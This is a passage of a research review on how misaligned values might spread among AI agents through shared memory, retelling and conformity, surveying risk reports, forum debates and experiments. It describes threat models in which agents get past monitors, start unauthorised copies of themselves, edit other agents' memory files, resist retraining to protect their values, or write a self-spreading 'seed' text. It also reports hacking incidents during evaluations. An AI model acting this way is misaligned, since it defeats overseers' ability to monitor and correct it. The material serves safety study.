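A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested asking how many similar AIs there are. A brilliant AI surrounded only by simple software has nothing to exchange ideas with. A large number of AIs that work in much the same way form a common pool, and the ideas that do well in it may differ from those that do well among people. Kokotajlo worried that while AIs are few and not very capable, they would mostly hold ordinary human ideas and seem aligned, even to themselves. It would become clear only after wide deployment that different ideas flourish among them. Such a pool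 already exists, since many agents now run on a handful of models.

Text memory may still be a poor environment for dangerous goals. One commenter on Mallen's post argued that a model's fixed weights limit what any note can make it do, and doubted that even a determined search would find a text memory that turns a current model into a schemer, an AI that secretly pursues its own goals. Researchers could run that search, and finding a single note that reliably had this effect would refute the claim. The agents that took up the idea of AI dominance in experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues are only a partial counterexample, because pushing a goal on teammates is not the same as scheming.

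The commenter was less confident about other forms of memory. Mallen mentions two that developers might adopt because they are useful. One is a bank of stored neural activity, which people can't read the way they read text. The other is online training, in which the developer retrains the model every few days on recent code and conversations. Both could carry a value that no one has written down.

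### Removal and the company risk reports

Developers can raise r by periodically deleting memories, and lower a by giving different groups of agents separate memory banks. Mallen also suggests monitoring the model with a copy that can't read its memories, so that the ideas stored there can't influence the monitor. But the monitor may then lack the background it needs to recognise a bad action. An agent that does read the memories may come to endorse a misaligned idea and choose not to report it.

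According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was the only company document that explicitly discussed this kind of spread for a particular model. Redwood found no substantive analysis of loss of control in the system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's card contained much more of the relevant evidence. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of loss of control but did not cover spread between agents.

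Anthropic's argument starts from a coding session in which Mythos Preview encounters something that triggers a misaligned goal. The model could try to spread the goal by pushing code, sending internal messages, or asking users to post on social media. All of these channels carry text, which automated monitors check and employees may happen to read. A secret code might get past them, but recent models struggle to write complex ciphers that monitors can't decode. If a long text spreading the goal reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably notice it. The first attempt might also attract attention without spreading.

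The open internet is harder to monitor, and agents could plan there unobserved. Here the report relies on the model's limited release and limited ability. It concludes that getting around the company's defences seems "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed by Mythos Preview".

Redwood Research largely agrees with this judgement about Mythos Preview but expects it to be out of date soon. A more capable agent might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, then edit other agents' memory files and system prompts or tamper with the servers that run the model. This could change other agents' values without having to persuade them. A good record with earlier models would offer limited reassurance, because the gains in planning, stealth and hacking ability that make a new model useful would also make this spread possible. Redwood also objects that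 Anthropic discussed the risk in one section but left it out of its overall assessment, which assumed that the model's motives would not change.

Anthropic and Redwood also differ over how many warnings there would be. Anthropic's case for monitoring assumes that a misaligned model would decide more or less independently at each good opportunity whether to attack. Even if a model with many opportunities attacked at the rate that maximizes its chance of attacking exactly once, there would be a 63% chance that it never attacked or did so at least twice, and repeated attacks give monitors more chances to catch one. Redwood thinks that attempts to spread misalignment could instead cluster where they are likely to succeed, because an agent without a good opportunity might not try. Logs of failed attempts would help to settle this. Anthropic's assumption looks sound if agents make frequent, clumsy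 attempts, but a long period without any would be harder to interpret.

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, lists eight pathways to catastrophe. Two involve helping future misaligned models, through hidden flaws in code or poisoned training data, but none of the eight is the spread of goals among running agents. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the report's central claim is that current models are bad at acting covertly. The report also says a model is highly unlikely to misbehave in deployment in a way that never appeared during training, which is the possibility Redwood's argument starts from.

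Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that misalignment is much less dangerous when it depends on context, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice such misalignment. By his account, the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

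A more direct approach would be to measure how long a goal survives before someone removes it, and how many agents hold it by then. As a step in this direction, Mallen proposes building artificial memory banks that contain misaligned ideas and testing how readily those ideas spread. It is harder to reproduce a memory that has built up over months of real use, with each note influencing the next.

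### Competition and domestication

Developers who notice a bad trait also have to be willing to give it up. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition may prevent this. His argument concerns whole AI systems and rests on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents may behave the same way most of the time, but they do better whenever breaking the law pays and nobody notices. Other companies copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown. A few careful developers could not stop it, because less altruistic agents would outcompete theirs. The process could also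 be fast, since AI generations might be only minutes apart.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly, for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems has behaved selfishly, whatever its goals. Because companies spread these traits, Hendrycks's argument does not need the premise about recruiting, but it depends heavily on the claim that people will not select against the traits.

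Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where evolutionary biology and economics would use a model. Harris's later model of self-designing AIs partly addresses this criticism. In that model, the outcome depends on what the people who allocate computing power reward.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point without equations. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how accurate copying is and how much success depends on an individual's own features. They argue that the most important dimension for AI is how far intelligent agents direct the process.

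Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people kill dogs that attack them or prevent them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and current AI systems meet that test. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he shows that AI development involves selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but his conclusion requires selection that no one is steering.

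The critics acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. People breed fighting dogs too, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. The critics also claim only that markets sometimes reward caution. They cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial competition, with help from regulation and from customers who cared about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. AI is harder to regulate because it can go wrong in many more ways and engineers understand it less well. However, breeders selected deliberately for millennia without knowing how inheritance worked. Whether the market for agents resembles aviation is an empirical question, and one sign would be whether companies lose customers after their agents misbehave.

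A selfish AI that understood how people select among systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply is effective against Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection creating selfishness. It is less effective against Redwood's version, in which a rare event creates the goal and selection only has to keep it.

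The domestication objection is also weaker for values than for models. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision would "go feral", and that Hendrycks's fears could then be justified. Companies decide which models to release, but agents write notes and pass them on without anyone approving each one, so even a domesticated model can have a memory file full of ideas that spread with little supervision. Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection is weaker when AI developers borrow improvements from one another, because borrowing mixes the lines of descent. That is a reasonable point about models, but borrowing is how values reproduce, since they pass from one agent to another.

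### Rival values

Even if long-term goals spread faster than developers remove them, other values may spread even faster. One commenter on Mallen's post expected short-term values to win. If developers keep only memories that prove useful on six-month projects, three years allows six rounds of selection. Judging memories daily allows more than a thousand, so habits that bring immediate success have far more chances to improve and spread. The commenter therefore expected careless work and the gaming of tests to spread through memory before any desire for power did.

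The same commenter thought that selection among text memories would be milder than reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model that had not become power-seeking during reinforcement learning was therefore, in the commenter's view, unlikely to become so after a few rounds of note-keeping. The commenter accepted that this argument is weaker when a developer works hard to prevent scheming during training but does nothing about it afterwards.

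One reply in the same discussion was that agents who care about their project have more reason to think about their successors during deployment than during training. Work done in a training exercise normally has no effect on the world once the exercise ends, whereas a real project continues, and later instances of the model may help or ruin it. Both sides agreed that a good result in training lowers the risk, but they disagreed about how much. A large archive of agents' notes would provide evidence, since researchers could see which notes other agents copied most and how far into the future the aims in those notes extended.

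Aligned values are the other rivals, because the reasoning about recruitment applies to any lasting goal, including one that developers intended. In an example from the discussion of Mallen's post, an agent is asked to improve human oversight of AI and sees that it could score higher by cheating. If it works honestly, training may replace it with a version that cheats, so it has a reason to protect its honesty from further training. This is uncomfortable for developers even though honesty is a good value, because an agent that guards its values is harder to correct when those values are wrong.

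If agents with the intended values were as persuasive as agents with a rival goal, a would equal c, and any removal at all would eventually eliminate the rival. Developers also support the intended values, so agents that hold them can report problems openly, and resetting an agent to the original model restores them. But Hendrycks's point about scruples favors the rival, since an agent willing to deceive has more ways to recruit. Developers may also want aligned agents not to influence other systems' values, in which case c would be low and only agents with the rival goal would be recruiting. Researchers can test which side has the advantage by putting both kinds of agent in one group and counting the conversions each way. The warned agents in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues won many such exchanges, but the researchers had prepared them beforehand.

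## Experiments on what models keep and change when they retell

Even a very persuasive value can get lost as it spreads, because an agent that adopts it usually has to put it into new words for the next agent. Psychologists have a standard method for studying such losses, called a transmission chain. The first participant reads a text and writes out a version of it, the second reads only that version and writes another, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in *Remembering* (1932). To run a chain with a language model, researchers send each new version to a fresh session of the model, with the same instruction each time.

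The method isolates content bias by removing other reasons to prefer an idea. Participants don't know who wrote the text, how many others agree with it or how well those others have done, so conformity and success bias can't affect the retelling. Each text is also retold exactly once, so for whole texts the covariance term of the Price equation, which measures selection, is zero, and any trend comes from changes made in retelling. Within a text, though, details compete for space, and a model that keeps one and drops another has in effect selected between them.

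### Which details survive a summary

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. In most of the experiments, they asked it for a shorter summary of a story and said it could omit information. They fed each summary back with the same prompt, for three steps in all, and ran five chains per experiment. Human coders checked which information from the original remained.

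Each experiment mixed content that people tend to pass on with content that they tend to drop. In one story, a wife cooks for a dinner party at which her husband hopes to earn a promotion, which fits a gender stereotype, but she also goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which doesn't. In another, a girl flying to Australia gets an upgrade to business class but also sits near a man with a nasty cold. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people:

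| Favoured content | Compared with | Advantage in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as a shoe that can cause sprained ankles | Other negative or neutral product information | 52 points |
| Social information, such as a student's affair with a professor | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange parts of invented creation myths | Other parts | 8 points |
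| Details that fit a gender stereotype | Details that contradict it | 6 points |

In its summaries, the model also interpreted most ambiguous details negatively. For example, a man who takes an old woman's bag could be helping her or robbing her.

ChatGPT differed from people in two notable ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first retelling, while people had at first kept more of the details that broke the stereotype. Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the model's biases to its training text, which contains many stories about threats and scandals because people have long preserved and repeated them.

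Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single step would have been enough to reveal the biases. The results come from one model and one prompt, and models mostly delete content when asked for a shorter text. Experiments would need longer chains and other instructions to show how content changes when a model can rewrite it freely.

### Measuring an attractor

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps, starting from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Six models each ran every combination of text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, are all old now.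 Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

One of the starting texts is a furious comment in which a Vietnam veteran calls someone an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard" and says they are no friend. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased the comment 50 times, the writer was still ending a friendship, but in measured language. When the instruction was to continue the text instead, the final text was a eulogy for a dear friend.

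To locate the attractors that cultural attraction theory describes, Perez and colleagues compared the score of each starting text with the score at the end of its chain and fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × starting score

If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, texts end where they started. If s is 0, they all end at the same score wherever they started. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − s. Its position is the score that a chain would leave unchanged, and setting the final score equal to the starting score gives

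position = I/(1 − s)

Suppose a gloomy text starts at −0.6 on a positivity scale from −1 to 1 and ends at 0.2, while a cheerful text starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.48. The starting scores differ by 1.4 and the final scores by 0.28, so s is 0.28/1.4 = 0.2. The gloomy text then gives I = 0.2 − 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.32. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its position is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Both texts moved towards 0.4, so the gloomy one became more positive and the cheerful one less positive. A second chain of the same length would take them to 0.36 and about 0.42, removing 80% of the remaining distance to 0.4.

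The same formula gives the 75% resting share in the earlier example of attraction without selection, where I was 0.3 and s was 0.6. In that example, strength described a single restatement, but here it describes a whole chain, so strengths from chains of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

Fitting a single line can also miss an attractor. In the Llama 3 chains, positivity scores split into two clusters. If gloomy texts all became very gloomy and cheerful ones very cheerful, the slope would be close to 1, which would indicate almost no attraction even though there would be two attractors.

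With this measure, Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. These instructions differ in more than the freedom they allow, so the researchers also used a single instruction and varied only the size of the requested changes, from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was again stronger when models had more freedom, for every property except length.

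Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, which lay close to zero toxicity. Fine-tuning seems to contribute to their strength. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after their training as assistants, the toxicity attractors appeared stronger afterwards but had hardly moved.

A model's first answer was a poor predictor of the text at the end of the chain. In one comparison, texts from Mistral 7B were less toxic than those from Llama 3 8B after one step, but by the ninth step the Llama texts were much less toxic. Developers who compare models on single answers could therefore choose the worse one for a system in which agents rework each other's text. Content can also change after a long stable period. In one chain from the smaller study that Perez and colleagues published earlier in 2024, a story's meaning changed little from step 14 to step 41 and then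 shifted.

### Moral and political content on a newer model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains on a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent received a text with the instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps each for every starting text.

The retellings began with a short news article about a plan to renovate libraries. Of the 26 details tracked, about nine remained at the end, and most of the losses came within the first 20 steps. The name of the town survived in every chain. Hedges and attributed claims, such as a councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic, had a half-life of one step.

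Expressed confidence moved in both directions. Ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, started with confidence scores between 2.4 and 7.2 out of 10 and all ended close to 4.4 after 100 steps. The gap between the more tentative half and the more certain half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which implies a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of about 0.92.

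For political content, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote texts about either allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes or a controversial speaker on campus. Each text contained one strong and one weak argument for each side. The side an argument supported made almost no difference overall, with 19% of the key concepts surviving on one side and 20% on the other. By strength, 25% of the concepts in strong arguments survived, compared with 14% in weak ones. The researchers based the labels "strong" and "weak" on earlier research into what persuades people, and checked them with a language model rather than with new human raters.

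Strong arguments largely lost their advantage when models retold each argument on its own. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its concepts alone but only 14% alongside the others, while the free-speech argument kept 18% alone and 27% alongside the others. There were only eight arguments, and the overall difference between strong and weak ones in how much they lost to competition was not statistically significant. Still, measuring how well a value survives in a message of its own could overestimate how well it would survive in a crowded memory file.

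Disagreement also tended to disappear. One text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data and attributed each to the people who held it. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived. Later versions tended to present the topic as a framework with components, and 41% of the final texts no longer mentioned any trade-off. The later versions seldom favoured one view. But a value that starts a chain as somebody's opinion could end it as a general principle, and a later agent would have less reason to question it.

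Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each with a different emotion, and had Gemini retell each version in a hundred separate chains. After 100 steps, a judge model still detected the original emotion in 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones. It detected moral disgust in only 4% of the posts that began with it, and most of those posts had come to express hope. Because each emotion was tested with a single post, the results show how consistently Gemini treats that post. Moral disgust might survive more often in other posts.

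The intended reader mattered too. When the researchers asked for a version for a human reader at the end of each chain, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27% in that one step. If this holds more generally, people who supervise agents through summaries will read calmer accounts than the agents pass to one another.

These results seem to conflict with those from 2023, when ChatGPT favoured negative content. They can both be true, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events stayed in a story, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the emotional tone of a text. A model could keep the sprained ankles and still describe them gently. The models and instructions also differed, and instructions can create a pattern that looks like the model's own bias. For this reason, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran another telephone experiment without any directives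 about accuracy, leaving the agents with little more than a request to relay the message. The preference for negative content is therefore better read as a finding about one model under one prompt than as a fixed property of language models.

### Conversations without a task

In the least constrained setting, two copies of a model simply talk. Unlike in a chain, both copies see the whole conversation. In its system card for Claude 4 (2025), Anthropic described connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4 with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity and profuse thanks, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725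 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

Claude reached the same state less often in automated safety tests that assigned it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It did so within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network with layers of darknet nodes and ended with Buddhist-sounding verse. The attractor displaced a harmful plan in this case, but it could displace useful work in the same way.

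The end state may not reflect something Claude values. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual part began. A model aiming for bliss would have had a reason to stay. A small habit could produce the same result without any aim, for example if each reply were slightly warmer and more abstract than the last. Claude did describe the transcripts as joyful when Anthropic showed them to it, but it could describe a state favourably without steering towards it.

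Conversations between copies of other models end differently. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), from a research programme under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes 30-turn conversations started from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed procedures and revised them through numbered versions. Copies of Grok drifted into word salad. When two copies of GPT-5.2 had to talk about climbing, they ended by repeating "Grades are local".

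A prompt that banned frameworks, systems and numbered versions only delayed the effect. GPT-5.2 still produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. Combining the ban with a definite topic worked better. Three conversations about climbing stayed on climbing, although the copies analysed a slipping foot much as an engineer would analyse a fault. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that attraction weakens as the task becomes more constrained.

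Training can change these end states. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* also covers OLMo, an open model whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. In one line of OLMo models, the version after basic fine-tuning repeated stock assistant phrases. The version after training on preferred answers had more varied conversations, including programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations settled into short meditative exchanges. In the comments, the post's author suggested that long conversations push a model back towards how it behaved before its training as an assistant, but added that something more interesting might be going on.

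The same discussion considered whether GPT-5.2 "likes" engineering. One reply compared the model to a person who eats every potato chip in the bowl even though, on reflection, they are full. This report defines a value as a lasting tendency across situations. GPT-5.2's tendency to build systems arguably counts, since it persisted through a change of topic and an explicit ban. The case for the bliss state is weaker, because the option to leave was enough to prevent it.

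In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok, unprompted, invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. They then composed a "seed" text, which they described as a virus, meant to make any AI that read it adopt the same commitment. Later Claude objected that they were only reworking their own outputs, and the conversation trailed off into symbols. The episode shows that models can produce an idea designed to spread itself without being asked, but no third agent read the seed, so it doesn't show that such an idea would spread. It does make it less surprising that similar themes recur in engineered mind viruses.

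### Retelling a value and holding it

Agents in a chain have to pass on what they receive, and they never have to act on it. To find out whether an agent that relays a plea to protect whales also holds that value, researchers would have to give it a later task in which protecting whales requires giving something up. They would also have to let agents choose between messages to learn whether the plea spreads more than competing messages. Chain experiments so far have done neither, so they measure only the second term of the Price equation, the change that occurs during transmission.

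These experiments provide estimates of m, the share of hosts that lose a value through restatement, which is a parameter in the models of competing values. In those models, a value persists only if its net advantage in winning over agents exceeds m. If the loss per step is constant, m is 0.5 for a half-life of one step, about 0.2 for three steps, and less than 0.01 for 100 steps. A value that depends on a hedge or qualification would therefore need a very large advantage to survive the kind of retelling that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied.

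The values developers intend often come with exceptions, which can be lost in retelling. "Help the user unless it would harm someone else" may become "help the user" after a few summaries. If such values existed only in messages, they would erode quickly. But developers also train them into the weights, so each agent applies them again when it restates a message. This training probably explains part of models' tendency to make language more polite and moderately confident. The same tendency affects rival values that arrive in messages, so an extreme or abusive one is likely to become milder as agents restate it.

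An agent that copies a passage word for word into another agent's memory file avoids this filter. If the agents that hold a value insist on its original wording, the value could therefore keep a qualification, or an instruction to recruit others, that summarizing would soon remove.

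## Experiments on conformity in groups of agents

Unlike agents in a transmission chain, agents that share a project can often tell how many others hold a view, because they can read each other's messages and notes. They may then go along with the majority. In the mathematical models, this conformity protects the majority view, whether good or bad. Among real agents, the outcome depends on how strongly language models follow a majority and what they would choose without one.

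### Groups that settle against their own leaning

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured both in groups of 50 agents. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and each supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which of the two it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and didn't see its own previous opinion. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs.

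One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" versus "biological sex classification". Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B that began evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents began with biological sex classification, some runs ended with nearly everyone on one side and some on the other. When 90% began with it, virtually every run stayed there. But on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma groups moved to renewable energy from every starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, also moved to a single opinion on the gender pair wherever they started.

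One rule fitted almost all of these cases. Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support opinion B, so that m runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). The probability that an agent picks A is then

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent, and an agent with a β of zero picks at random. The number h is the model's own leaning, positive if the model favours A. Physicists use the same rule for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with any outside field.

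When β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent picks A 69% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 4% of the time when all the others support B.

To see where such a group ends up, count an agent as +1 if it picks A and −1 if it picks B. Its average is then 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops changing, apart from random fluctuations, when this average equals the current m:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

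With these numbers, the equation has three solutions. At m = 0.98, about 99% of agents support A. At m = −0.87, about 94% support B, even though every agent leans towards A. The third, m = −0.43, is a tipping point. If more than about 28% of agents support A, the group moves towards A, and otherwise towards B.

A stronger leaning brings the tipping point and the stuck state closer together, until they meet and disappear. Where they meet, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so its slope is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at that point, this is β(1 − m²). Setting it to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β) for a group stuck on B, which is possible only if β is above 1. Solving the equation for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting the value of m gives the boundary:

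h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

If β is 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with a weaker leaning than this can stay stuck on the opinion it leans against. A leaning of 0.27 is fairly large, since an agent with it picks its favoured opinion 74% of the time in an evenly split group.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by choosing 20 pairs at random for each model and starting groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. Groups inside the boundary tended to keep that opinion, while groups outside it returned to the one the model leaned toward.

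In the study, "misaligned" means only that a group is stuck on an option that goes against its own leaning. A group that leans towards cats and settles on dogs counts as misaligned, and so would a group that leans towards something cruel and settles on something decent. The 60% figure therefore does not directly measure how many human values a group could lose. If developers have trained a strong preference into a model, h may be large enough to put the group outside the boundary, as with renewable energy.

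The models were also either small or ran with little or no reasoning before they answered. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt, and the S-shape appeared with all of them, although the wording could move a pair across the boundary. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed steady or rose as group size increased, while the leaning tended to weaken, so large groups may get stuck more easily. Within each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more closely, but the difference was large in only one family.

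It is less clear why the models conform. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, in which an agent treats other answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which it goes along to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Forty-nine votes for dogs are poor evidence about which animal to support. A model might also just be continuing a list that repeats one answer. An agent with a real task and evidence it could check could rely on more than a count of opinions, so these experiments may overestimate how much a majority sways agents in ordinary work.

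### Why a group stays tipped

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents, which always supported the same opinion. In one test, 35 of them shifted a group of 50 Gemma agents to "biological sex classification", and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. In another test, 225 stubborn agents shifted a group away from renewable energy, but the group returned to it once the stubborn agents were gone.

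The agents in the first group did not remember the stubborn agents. Each one read the opinions of the others, and by then nearly all of those had changed. The next agent therefore saw a large majority for the new opinion and adopted it, adding to the majority that later agents saw. Removing 35 names from the list made no difference because the rest of the list was already one-sided. The group in the second test went back because its leaning was outside the boundary, where there was no stuck state.

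If a value is a lasting tendency across situations, the agents in the tipped group had not acquired one. Asked alone, any of them would again answer according to the model's own leaning and, as De Marzo and colleagues point out, would pass a standard safety test. The opinion lasted only because the agents kept showing it to each other. In this set-up, developers could undo the shift by resetting the list to an even split, without retraining. That would not work if the agents had written the opinion into their own memory files.

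Agents react to the opinions they see, which may differ from the opinions other agents hold. A few agents that post constantly can look like a majority. Someone could also show a single agent a made-up list of peers, and De Marzo and colleagues suggest that this would get around a model's safety training.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

In the opinion experiments, agents gained nothing by agreeing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) rewarded agreement in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using a test called the naming game. Two agents from a group of 24 each choose a letter from the same list of ten, without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The researchers then repeat the game with other randomly chosen pairs. Agents can see their own last five games, but nobody tells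 them that they belong to a group.

Groups on all four models tested came to agree on a letter. Groups on three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, where a round is as many games as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. None of the groups had a leader or were told to agree as a group.

The groups favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M in 50.8% of their first games, which is no different from chance, but all 40 groups settled on M. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents were also neutral at first, and 26 of their 40 groups settled on M.

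The preference came from how the models reacted to their history. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas a model that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. By the third game, the average chance of picking M had risen to 56%. Agents then met M more often in successful games, which led them to choose it again. In terms of the earlier models, a content bias favoured M, but it appeared only once agents had interacted.

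In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in eleven pairs of words that can reveal social bias, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible history of up to five games. This let them simulate large groups by drawing from the records instead of running the model each time.

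Groups could amplify or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o groups mostly showed only mild effects. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents behaved nearly alike on all four models, but Qwen and Phi groups tended to settle on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

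Group size mattered too. In a small group, a word that got ahead by luck could win. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. A developer who tests one agent, or even twenty, could therefore wrongly predict which of two options thousands of agents will adopt.

These results apply best to choices where matching is useful in itself, such as which side of the road to drive on. Agents that work together face many such choices, including how to name files and what counts as a finished task. Honesty is different, because an honest answer does not become a mistake when other agents lie. The naming game measures how a group coordinates, and showing that agents give up something they care about to match others would take a separate experiment.

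### How many agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced some of its members with committed agents that always played the other letter. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of a group had to be committed before the rest switched. For language models, the share depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with:

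| Model | Committed share that overturned the favoured letter | Committed share that overturned the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |

The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In a Llama 2 group, two thirds of the agents had to be committed to the less favoured letter before the rest adopted it. Each figure comes from ten runs or fewer, so small differences between models may not mean much, but the range from 0 to 67% shows that no single tipping share applies to all language models.

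Even for one model, the threshold depends on which conventions are competing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, tested every pairing of eight words for emotions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to move the group from one of these words to another, but the reverse move took more than 63%. A convention can resist one rival but be vulnerable to another, so a group may reach a new convention in two easy moves, through an intermediate one, when the direct move is very hard. Fewer than 10% of the possible two-step routes needed less total commitment than the direct one. The same method could move a group from a harmful convention to a safer one.

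In all of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Real agents tend to have a few regular contacts, and some have far more contacts than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated the naming game with 10,000 agents on networks of this kind. On the network where the number of contacts varied most, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when those agents had the most contacts, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest.

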